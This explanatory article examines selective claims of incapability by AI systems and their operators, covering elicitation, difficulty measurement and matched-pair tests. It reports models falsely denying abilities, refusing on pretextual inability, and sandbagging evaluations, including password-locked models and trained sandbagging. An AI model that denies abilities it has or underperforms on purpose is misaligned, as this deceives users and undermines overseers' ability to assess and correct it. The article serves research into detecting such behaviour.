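# Selective claims of incapability by AI systems and their operators

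## What is a selective claim of incapability?

A claim of incapability is a statement by an AI system, or by the company that builds or runs it, that it cannot do something. The claim is selective when the task would reduce harm and the same party does comparably hard tasks that are profitable. No field studies such claims under this name, but several address related questions. Machine-learning researchers ask whether a model hides abilities during tests, philosophers ask what "able to" means, and lawyers ask what a company could feasibly have done.

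In a hypothetical case, an online betting company uses a system to rank its four million customers every night by how likely each is to bet the next day, and sends offers to those at the top. A regulator asks the company to find the customers, perhaps four thousand, who are gambling their way into debt. The company replies that its systems cannot identify customers at risk.

The reply may be true. The company learns from each day's betting which of its predictions were correct, which gives the ranking system millions of new training examples, whereas customers rarely tell a bookmaker that they have missed a rent payment. Still, both tasks involve sorting people by a probability, with the same data and the same engineers. The company has given no sign that it tried to find the customers in debt.

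The meaning of the reply depends first on who makes it. Here it is the operator, the company that builds or runs the system. In other cases it is the system itself, as when a chatbot says it cannot search the web. A model and the product around it have different abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface and web access. A model without a browser cannot look anything up, but its operator can give it one, so it may be true that the model cannot search but false that the operator cannot make it search.

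Finding the customers in debt is the protective task, one whose success would reduce harm to users or others. Ranking customers by likely bets is the comparison task, a profitable task of similar difficulty. (Showing that the difficulty is similar takes separate measurements.) The shortfall is how far the observed performance on the protective task falls below what the comparison task predicts. A shortfall does not prove bad faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system can do very well on hard benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

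That leaves the word "cannot", which causes most of the trouble.

### Six meanings of "cannot"

The strongest claim of incapability is that something is impossible in principle, and some claims of this kind are sound. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski proved that for rule-like capabilities judged by their worst case, a finite set of tests run from outside a system cannot in general certify a property of the whole system, even when it is only a logic circuit of limited size. This proof supports a developer that says it cannot guarantee from such tests alone that its model will never break a rule, but the betting company has no mathematical support for its claim.

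"Cannot" may also mean that a task is beyond current methods. Such a claim holds only for a particular time, and it depends on whose methods are meant. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates capabilities that are latent in a model, which a user can bring out by prompting or by steering its internal workings, from capabilities that are absent, which the model can acquire only through further training. A user cannot add an absent capability, but the operator may be able to do so with a month's work.

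A speaker who says a system can't do a task often means that it can't do it reliably enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny bound, success is statistically impossible; above a higher bound, the model solves the task dependably; in between, results vary from one attempt to the next. The right upper bound depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose the betting company builds a detector that catches 90% of the customers in debt and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will find 3,600 of the 4,000 customers in debt but also flag nearly 40,000 who aren't, so only about one flag in twelve will be right. That is far too inaccurate for closing accounts but may be good enough for deciding who gets a phone call.

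Unreliability overlaps with the next meaning, too costly. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs the first answer to be right will call the task impossible, while someone who can easily check answers will call it expensive. When a claim is about cost, a regulator can at least ask for a figure and dispute it.

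Sometimes "cannot" means only that nobody has attempted the task, so the speaker does not know whether it can be done. Sometimes it means that the speaker is unwilling. *Won't vs. Can't*, a research note from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opens with a parent who has decided that a small child has had enough raisins and tells her that there are none left.

A speaker can shift between these meanings of "cannot" without changing the word. The betting company tells the regulator that it cannot identify customers at risk, and the regulator takes this to mean that no method exists. When an academic points to a published method, the company says it cannot identify them accurately enough. When asked how accurate the method was on its own customers, the company says it cannot justify the expense of finding out. Each reply may be honest on its own, but the claim has changed from one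 about what is possible to one about the company's budget.

The same blurring occurs in research on chatbots. The labelling guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) puts "cannot", "will not" and "is unable to" into a single category, refusal, which covers any declining of a task, whatever reason the system gives. This suits the guide's purpose of identifying where a response declines. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, separate the reasons: lack of capacity, the provider's policy, the ethics of the request, or no reason at all. They argue that the choice of reason shifts responsibility, because claiming inability places the fault with the speaker, citing policy places it with an outside authority, and objecting on moral grounds places it with the person who asked. When they gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, most of the models justified their refusals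 mainly on ethical grounds, so false claims of incapacity are evidently not the usual way for models to decline harmful requests.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Why a model outputs "I cannot" depends on how developers train it. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no settled way of handling requests. In post-training, the developers show it examples of good answers, reward some outputs and penalise others. Much of a model's refusal behaviour comes from this stage. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), the refusals among the training examples greatly affect how safely a model behaves and how often it fabricates information, yet most such datasets remain proprietary. Outsiders therefore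 seldom know whether a developer trained a model to output "I cannot".

Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks with a rule for what counts as success and reporting a score. The score depends heavily on how they run the test. Capability elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the techniques: writing prompts that break a task into steps, providing tools such as a command line, choosing the best of many attempts, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testers who skip them measure less than the system can do, which is called under-elicitation.

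Even a well-elicited score mixes ability with tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call the tendency a propensity and model it differently from ability. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where θ now stands for the propensity, and rescale the product so that success is likely only between the limits b₁ and b₂. Their example is a choice among $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system takes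 the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to calculate the expected values.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an older philosophical account of human ability: a model can do a thing if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has intentions. They count an output as a try when the best explanation of it is that the model was aiming at the task, and they test this by changing the prompt. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The tester discards every output that fails the test and counts successes among the rest. On this account, a refusal is not evidence of inability, because the model did not attempt the task, and if a model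 always refuses, the tester has no attempts to count.

### Why failures prove so little

Harding and Sharadin's definition also explains why "can" is easier to prove than "cannot". One set of conditions in which the system succeeds is enough to prove "can", but proving "cannot" would require showing that it fails with every prompt, tool and amount of computing time, and nobody can try them all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper one.

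A single success can refute the claim that a task is impossible for a model, but the model may have succeeded by luck or memorised the answer from its training data, so the success should be repeatable on fresh examples. Refuting the claim that a model is "not reliable enough" requires measuring how often it succeeds.

One failed question is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty reading of the answer among the other possible causes. Many failures support a limited conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a negative finding as a statistical test of whether the true success rate is below a chosen threshold. A model exactly at a 1% threshold has a 0.99ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, which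 first drops below 5% at n = 299. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

More trials would not entirely close the gap either. Three hundred failures with a low-effort prompt are good evidence about that prompt, but to learn anything about the system, a reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried. That requires an effort record, which is an account of the staff, computing power, time and money that went into the task. Usually only the party making the claim has one.

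### Five explanations of a shortfall

When a system does worse on the protective task than its performance on the comparison task would suggest, there are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. A tester should expect different results depending on which are true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Real inability | Scores stay low under better prompts, better tools and other testers, and the stated purpose of the test makes no difference. |
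| Under-elicitation | Scores rise as testers put in more work, whatever the stated purpose of the test. |
| Trained refusal | The system declines some topics and accepts others of equal difficulty; rewording the request or undoing the refusal training brings the ability back. |
| Sandbagging | Scores drop when the system has grounds to expect that a high score will bring a penalty. |
| Operator's choice | The shortfall follows budgets and settings, and shrinks when the operator, or someone else with the same model, commits resources. |

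All five can apply to a chatbot, but not to every system. The betting company's ranking system only outputs numbers and cannot refuse, so the regulator can set aside trained refusal and, realistically, any strategy by the system.

A trained refusal can look exactly like an honest report of ignorance. In Anthropic's note, an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, typically said that it could draw a cat out of text characters but denied having any such ability when the subject was a bomb. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare how "don't know" and "not allowed" refusals shifted the internal states of six models. The two shifts had similar directions, with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the closest layer, where 1 would mean identical. Signals specific to each kind of refusal emerged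 mainly in the later layers. The true reason for a refusal may therefore be detectable inside a model even when the wording doesn't reveal it, though the researchers had fixed the reasons for these refusals in advance.

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whether the AI system or its developer intends it. One possible sign is a score well below chance on forced-choice questions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that clinicians look for such scores when they suspect a patient of faking poor memory, because someone who avoids the right answer that consistently must know it. This check can easily miss sandbagging in AI systems, because small models told to do badly tended towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

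A higher score after more effort shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that anyone was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of models built to underperform, but sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

### Who gains from a low score

Most research on sandbagging concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. A claim to lack such an ability reassures people, whereas a claim to be unable to do a protective task gives the speaker an excuse for not doing it. In both cases the speaker stands to gain if others believe the claim.

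*Propensities Please* (2026) argues that a model has an incentive to sandbag only if it believes that it is being evaluated and that a high score might have bad consequences. In the paper's experiment, a model was trained on synthetic documents describing such consequences, then given ordinary data-analysis questions with a note calling them a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Its rate of sandbagging on these questions rose from 43% before the training to 96% after it. Anthropic suggests that a model that prefers to be deployed might hide harmful abilities to improve its chances, but also raises the more mundane possibility that models copy the human habit of behaving better when observed.

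It is easier to see how a developer gains from a low score. Developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs, so a low score can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier release. Taylor and colleagues allow for a malicious developer that trains a model to fool its examiners, but a developer can also get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation. Elicitation is laborious, and a team that would spend weeks raising a coding score that customers will see has little reason to do the same for a score that would delay the product. A forum critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses the leading developers of under-eliciting in this way and of publishing too little for outsiders to judge how badly. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, however, requires signatories to use elicitation methods that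 are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

For a protective task, the benefit of claiming incapability is avoiding the duties that knowledge would bring. Once the betting company has a list of customers in debt, it must stop sending them offers or explain why it didn't, and some of them are probably among its best customers.

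## How can two tasks be shown to be equally hard?

A regulator may suspect that the betting company would rather not know which customers are in debt, but the company can reasonably reply that finding them may be harder than predicting bets. To call the company's claim selective, the regulator needs to measure the difficulty of both tasks on the same scale. Researchers mainly build such scales from how long a task takes a skilled person or from which AI systems have passed it.

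### How long a person takes

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

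p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, measured as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is again the S-shaped curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

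METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on these software tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, a model's success rate reaches 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold difference that Kwa and colleagues measured.

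Time horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours in a March note on its statistical assumptions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

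Task length should be measured on a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. Judging a million advertisements is likewise a task of perhaps a minute, done a million times. Building a detector to judge them takes weeks or months, and a regulator should compare that project with building the system that targets the ads. A company can make protective work look enormous by quoting the number of ads, but its targeting system has to handle the same number.

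A task's price is a poor substitute for the time it takes as a measure of difficulty. METR found that the success of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, on a set of freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to what the jobs paid. METR could not explain this, but it is a reason not to assume that two projects are equally hard because they have equal budgets.

### Difficulty learned from test results

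Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school examinations, estimates every test taker's ability and every question's difficulty together from the record of who answered what correctly, without timing anyone. METR's curve closely resembles the standard model of ability, σ(a(θ − b)), with log₂ h in place of the ability θ and log₂ t in place of the difficulty b. However, METR fixes the difficulties beforehand.

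The simplest version, the Rasch model, describes each question by its difficulty alone. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies it with language models as the test takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) adds a second number, discrimination (the a in the formula), which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A question that strong and weak models answer about equally well has little effect on a model's score.

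Learned difficulty has a serious weakness for judging claims of incapability. If every developer has neglected protective tasks, all the models will fail them and the method will rate the tasks as very hard, which hides the neglect. Human time avoids this problem because a person's speed does not depend on what developers trained their models to do. But it can badly misjudge tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as clicking the right button on a screen. An investigator would therefore want both scales. If people finish the protective tasks quickly but every model does poorly on them, either machines are bad at this kind of work or nobody has trained them for it.

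There are also few models from which to estimate difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. To compensate, it uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. *BRIDGE* (2026) calibrates learned difficulty against known human times, so that testers can predict how long a new task would take people without timing anyone on it.

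### A shortfall of eight standard deviations

Suppose a system has an eight-hour horizon on its operator's profitable tasks, with a slope of 0.6. A regulator gives it 60 protective tasks, each of which takes a skilled person one hour. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so the system should pass each task with probability σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8), or about 86%. That predicts about 51 passes, but the system passes 30.

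If the 60 results are independent, the standard deviation of the number of passes is √(60 × 0.86 × 0.14), or about 2.7. The shortfall is about eight times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This figure rules out only bad luck, though. The calculation assumes that the horizon and task lengths are correct and that the results are independent, and all three assumptions are doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts by one system at one task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were, so repeating a task adds much less information than trying a new one.

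In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the usual error in a model's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. Task lengths are no more exact. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did.

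The table shows how much the result depends on such details.

| What is true of the test | Expected passes out of 60 | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as the regulator supposed | 51 | 8 |
| The 60 results come from ten tasks, six attempts each, and all attempts at a task turn out the same | 51 | 3.2 |
| The system's horizon is really four hours | 46 | 4.9 |
| The horizon is four hours and the protective tasks take two hours | 39 | 2.4 |
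| Insiders timed the protective tasks at one hour, but outsiders, who timed the profitable ones, would need eight | 30 | 0 |

Errors of this size are realistic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would move time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate barely changed, because the error affected every model equally. But if different people timed the protective and profitable tasks, such an error would distort a comparison between them.

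The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. A tenfold gap between horizons of 3 and 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller difference in ability than one between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

A shortfall that remains after all these corrections would still not show intent. Passing half of the one-hour tasks gives the system a one-hour horizon, an eighth of its horizon on profitable work. METR found much larger gaps between ordinary benchmarks, where nobody suspects a motive. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The regulator has good grounds to ask for the effort record, but not yet to accuse anyone.

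### What breaks the comparison

A model's skill is uneven even within one field. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports that models differ systematically in which questions favour them, so a single ability number cannot describe them fully. Its method places models and questions on a map and predicts a higher chance of success when the two are close. In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found, for instance, that a video's length was only weakly related to the difficulty of questions about it. METR sets a benchmark aside when more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. A regulator could apply the same rule to the protective tasks before calculating any shortfall.

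Differences in training data can produce a gap that looks like favouritism. The betting company, for example, has many labelled examples for bets and few for debt. An investigator could train the bet predictor on as few examples as the debt detector has and measure how much its performance drops. A handful of tasks that suit one system can also distort a comparison. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from almost twelve hours to just over seven, while most other models' horizons changed little. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a few optimisation problems, a type of task at which the model seemed especially good.

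Tasks also differ in whether a computer can check the answer. This matters because developers improve models by automatically rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics and badly where success is vague or slow to appear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much protective work is also hard to check. A platform may never learn whether a warning stopped someone from losing their savings, whereas it can tell within seconds whether a user clicked on an ad.

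A benchmark score on one task is a poor standard for judging a field record on another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An investigator who compared a benchmark score for profitable work with a field record for protective work could find a huge shortfall where none existed.

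Tasks also differ in whether someone is trying to defeat the system. Scammers rewrite their ads when a detector starts catching them, whereas people who see an ad do not try to defeat the system that predicts their clicks. The time a person needs to sort a fixed batch of ads does not measure this difficulty. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. A fair comparison task would have opponents too. For example, platforms also have to stop people who pay with stolen cards, and a platform that keeps up with card thieves cannot easily excuse its failure to catch scam ads by saying that scammers adapt.

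### What a wrong answer costs

The accuracy a system needs depends on its use, as with the betting company's debt detector. METR's January note says that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, a system with an eight-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about five minutes, if the curve holds that far from its midpoint.

Scam advertising, over which Meta has faced criticism, shows how the rarity of a target affects a claim of incapability. Suppose that 1% of a million ads, or 10,000, are scams. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 honest ads will flag 9,000 scams and 19,800 honest ads. Only about 31% of the 28,800 flagged ads are scams.

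This would be an excellent result in ad targeting. If 1% of users would buy a product, and a model could find a group in which 31% would, each ad shown to that group would bring in, on average, 31 times as many sales as one shown to a random user. A wrong guess would waste one ad. But if the platform banned every ad the scam detector flagged, it would remove more than two honest ads for every scam. A company that says it cannot reliably ban scams with this detector is therefore telling the truth, even if its ad targeting is no more accurate.

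But a platform can do other things with a flag. Let B be the benefit of acting against one scam and C the harm from acting against one honest ad. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if 9,000 × B exceeds 19,800 × C, that is, if C is less than about 45% of B. Bans may well fail this test, since a small business can lose much of its trade along with its account. An identity check that takes an honest advertiser ten minutes would probably pass, even if it stopped only half of the scams. Holding a new advertiser's ads for a day might pass too.

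Human review also works with an imprecise detector, because the detector only has to shorten the list. At five minutes each, reviewing 28,800 ads takes 2,400 hours, while reviewing the full million would take more than 83,000. If the reviewers were exactly as accurate as the detector and made independent mistakes, they would correctly confirm 8,100 scams and mistake about 400 honest ads for scams, so 95% of the resulting bans would be correct. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since honest ads that fool a detector are likely to look suspicious to people as well. Still, the company's statement about bans, though true, does not justify doing nothing. A regulator should ask which action the company says it cannot take, and how much accuracy that action requires.

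### Matched pairs

An investigator can reduce most of these problems with a matched-pair design, which compares two versions of a task that need the same skill, data and tools and differ only in purpose. For example, the betting company could list the customers it predicts will double their deposits next month. Its marketing team could use the list to choose whom to invite to a rewards scheme, and a safety team could use it to choose whom to call about debt. If the company makes the list for marketing, it can't claim to be unable to make it for the safety team. It can still argue that rising deposits are a poor sign of debt, but that is a separate claim that can be tested.

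With a chatbot, a tester can write both versions of a task. One prompt asks for a list of every fee in a loan contract so that the lender can raise them, and the other asks for the same list so that the borrower can dispute them. The tester does not need to know how hard the contract is. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) explains why for questions asked in several languages. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, ability minus difficulty. If a question has the same difficulty b in both versions, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities in each, the difference in log-odds is (θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂, and the difficulty cancels out.

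Suppose a tester runs 60 independent pairs, and in 38 of them the system passes both versions or fails both. Those 38 pairs are no evidence that purpose matters. In the other 22, the system passes only the profitable version 18 times and only the protective version 4 times. If purpose made no difference, each of the 22 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 tests.

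The cancellation depends on the two versions being equally hard, and changing the purpose can make them unequal. For example, the borrower's version might mention fraud and set off a trained refusal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* offers a way to find equally hard pairs, though it too compares languages instead of purposes.

The 2026 paper aligns the scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors. It then tests every other question for a remaining shift in difficulty, correcting for the false alarms that so many tests would produce. A regulator could do the same with purposes in place of languages and inspect the wording of any pair that stands out. The anchors have to be sound, because aligning the scales would hide a drop that affected every protective version equally.

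If a system performs clearly differently on matched versions of a task, the task's purpose affects its performance, but the cause could be a trained refusal, sandbagging or something else in the system's training. Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models by varying who benefits from a task. Operators are harder to test this way because companies seldom build the same system twice for two purposes. An investigator usually has to use the most similar profitable project as the comparison and estimate how hard it was.

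## Do AI systems deny or hide abilities they have?

In February 2025 Anthropic published *Won't vs. Can't*, a note that describes something close to a matched-pair test of its own models. A researcher asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, "morality aside", it was physically able to draw a given thing out of text characters. The prompts differed only in the thing named, and the model did not have to draw it. Claude 3 Sonnet answered yes for a cat, a mango, a cute puppy, a person skiing and two friends. It answered no for a bomb, death, a half-starved zombie puppy, tear gas and one person bullying another.

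The model replied that it could not make pictures out of text characters at all, but its drawing of the cat shows that it can. Although some of these subjects, such as death, are harder to draw than others, the model did not give difficulty as its reason.

The published pairs are cherry-picked, according to the note. Only about three quarters of the pairs the researcher tried produced one yes and one no. No pair split the other way, with a no for the pleasant subject and a yes for the unpleasant one, which is stronger evidence than the published pairs. Anthropic does not give the number of pairs, but even if there were only twelve, all nine splits would favor the pleasant subject by chance about once in 512 times.

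Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not behave like this, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely did, but Haiku's answers to search requests varied by subject. When the researcher asked for the top repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Haiku listed some about delicious fish, robins singing and the biblical story of Job. When asked for ones about rotten fish, robins fighting or the biblical story of the rape of Dinah, it replied that it could not search GitHub. The denial was true because Haiku had no internet access, and the subject affected only whether it mentioned this limitation. The repositories it listed came from memory or were made up.

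The note's last example is an anecdote about an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Copies of it had been browsing Wikipedia and editing spreadsheets for hours. When the researcher asked a fresh copy to find some photos on the web, it replied that it could not access the internet. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, and it clicked on the text editor next to Firefox. An unreliable system would also sometimes click on the wrong icon, so this case is weak evidence by itself.

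Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often its models deny abilities they have, or why. It does point out that a model's explanations can mislead anyone who audits the model by reading them. Claude 3 Sonnet gave a general lack of ability as its reason, but the actual cause was something about the subject.

### Refusals that claim inability

Such denials seem to be rare when the request is plainly harmful. Among the roughly 2,500 refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's policy and 1% claimed a lack of capacity. The true share claiming a lack of capacity could be several times higher, though still small, because the model that sorted the refusals by reason gave a different label from human annotators in 5 of 77 test cases (more than 6%).

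The word "can't" is probably more common than these figures suggest. A response such as "I can't help with that" gives no reason, so it would be counted in the 23%, though a user could take it for a claim of inability. Three older models (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) gave no reason in 68% to 92% of their refusals.

The wording of Anthropic's drawing prompt may explain why it produced so many denials. The prompt set morality aside and asked only what was physically possible, which discouraged the ethical reason most models give and left inability as the obvious way to decline. But the GitHub prompt had no such wording, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

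The evidence for a broader pattern comes from a single conversation, of which Lee (2025) analysed 86 turns in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*. The model readily assessed outside companies, including fictional ones. When the user asked it to assess its own provider, it replied that the function was not available or that it would need internal documents. It presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, so the lack of documents does not explain the difference.

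Lee calls this learned incapacity, after learned helplessness, a psychological term for when people who have suffered repeated harm beyond their control stop trying to solve even problems they could solve. Lee suggests that the cause is training that gives low rewards to answers on sensitive subjects. Lee also models the tendency to refuse as σ(β(A − C)), where A is the pressure from the provider's rules, C is the model's competence at the task, β is the sensitivity to the difference, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The formula explains little because Lee infers A and C from the conversation itself, so a refusal counts as a sign that the pressure was high.

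The 86 turns are also not independent tests, because a language model produces each reply from everything earlier in the conversation, and one refusal to discuss the provider probably makes the next more likely. Lee makes no causal claim and leaves replication to others. In a better test, several models would answer the same question about many companies, each time in a fresh conversation.

### Whether a model knows what it can do

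A simpler explanation for many false denials may be that the model lacks reliable information about its own abilities. Much of what a model outputs about itself comes from post-training. Claude 3 Sonnet could not produce image files, and training examples that taught it to say so may also have taught it to deny that it could make pictures of any kind. Its answers fit this explanation. Even when it said yes to a mango, it added that it could not make JPG or PNG files, and after saying yes to two friends, it denied that it could generate images in any way.

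Ignorance alone would not make the model's answer depend on the subject. Anthropic suggests that the word "physically" might have left the model unsure, so the subject decided its answer. On this account, Claude 3 Sonnet was mistaken about the bomb, not lying. But if its mistakes always lead it to decline, the user is no better off than if it had lied. An operator has less excuse than its model for such a mistake, since it can run the system and check the output.

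### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out deliberate denials of this kind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. If Claude decides to help with a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and it should not pass off worse work as its best. It need not explain why it is declining, but it should be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The constitution also treats secretly withholding effort on assigned tasks as a failure of safety, because it undermines human oversight.

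OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and now organises the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would break this rule if it denied an ability it knew it had or passed off deliberately poor work as its best. The revision probably changed little in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and effect.

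Under Anthropic's rules, a model may say "I won't draw that" without saying more, but it may not say "I can't" when it can. The rules don't prevent false claims by a model that is honestly wrong about its abilities. They also describe what the developers want, so finding out what the models actually do takes experiments.

### Underperformance on instruction

Anyone can check a false denial by asking the system to do the task anyway. Sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, is harder to detect because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. Researchers have therefore mostly studied sandbagging by producing it themselves. In some experiments they instruct the model to do badly, and in others they give it a reason to do badly and leave the choice to the model. Spontaneous sandbagging would happen on an ordinary test, without an instruction or a planted reason.

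Language models can selectively hide abilities when instructed to. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly only on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The researchers also trained "password-locked" models to hide a chosen ability unless the prompt contained a password. These models also hid the ability on benchmarks not used in training. Both the prompted and the password-locked models could aim for a particular score. Imitating a weaker model's answers was harder, and the password-locked models did it only moderately well.

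Capable models follow instructions to underperform better than weak ones do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and then told the model what accuracy to aim for. The report concludes that models with stronger reasoning and better instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging. Small models can comply crudely, as they tend to favour certain answer positions when told to do badly. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers.

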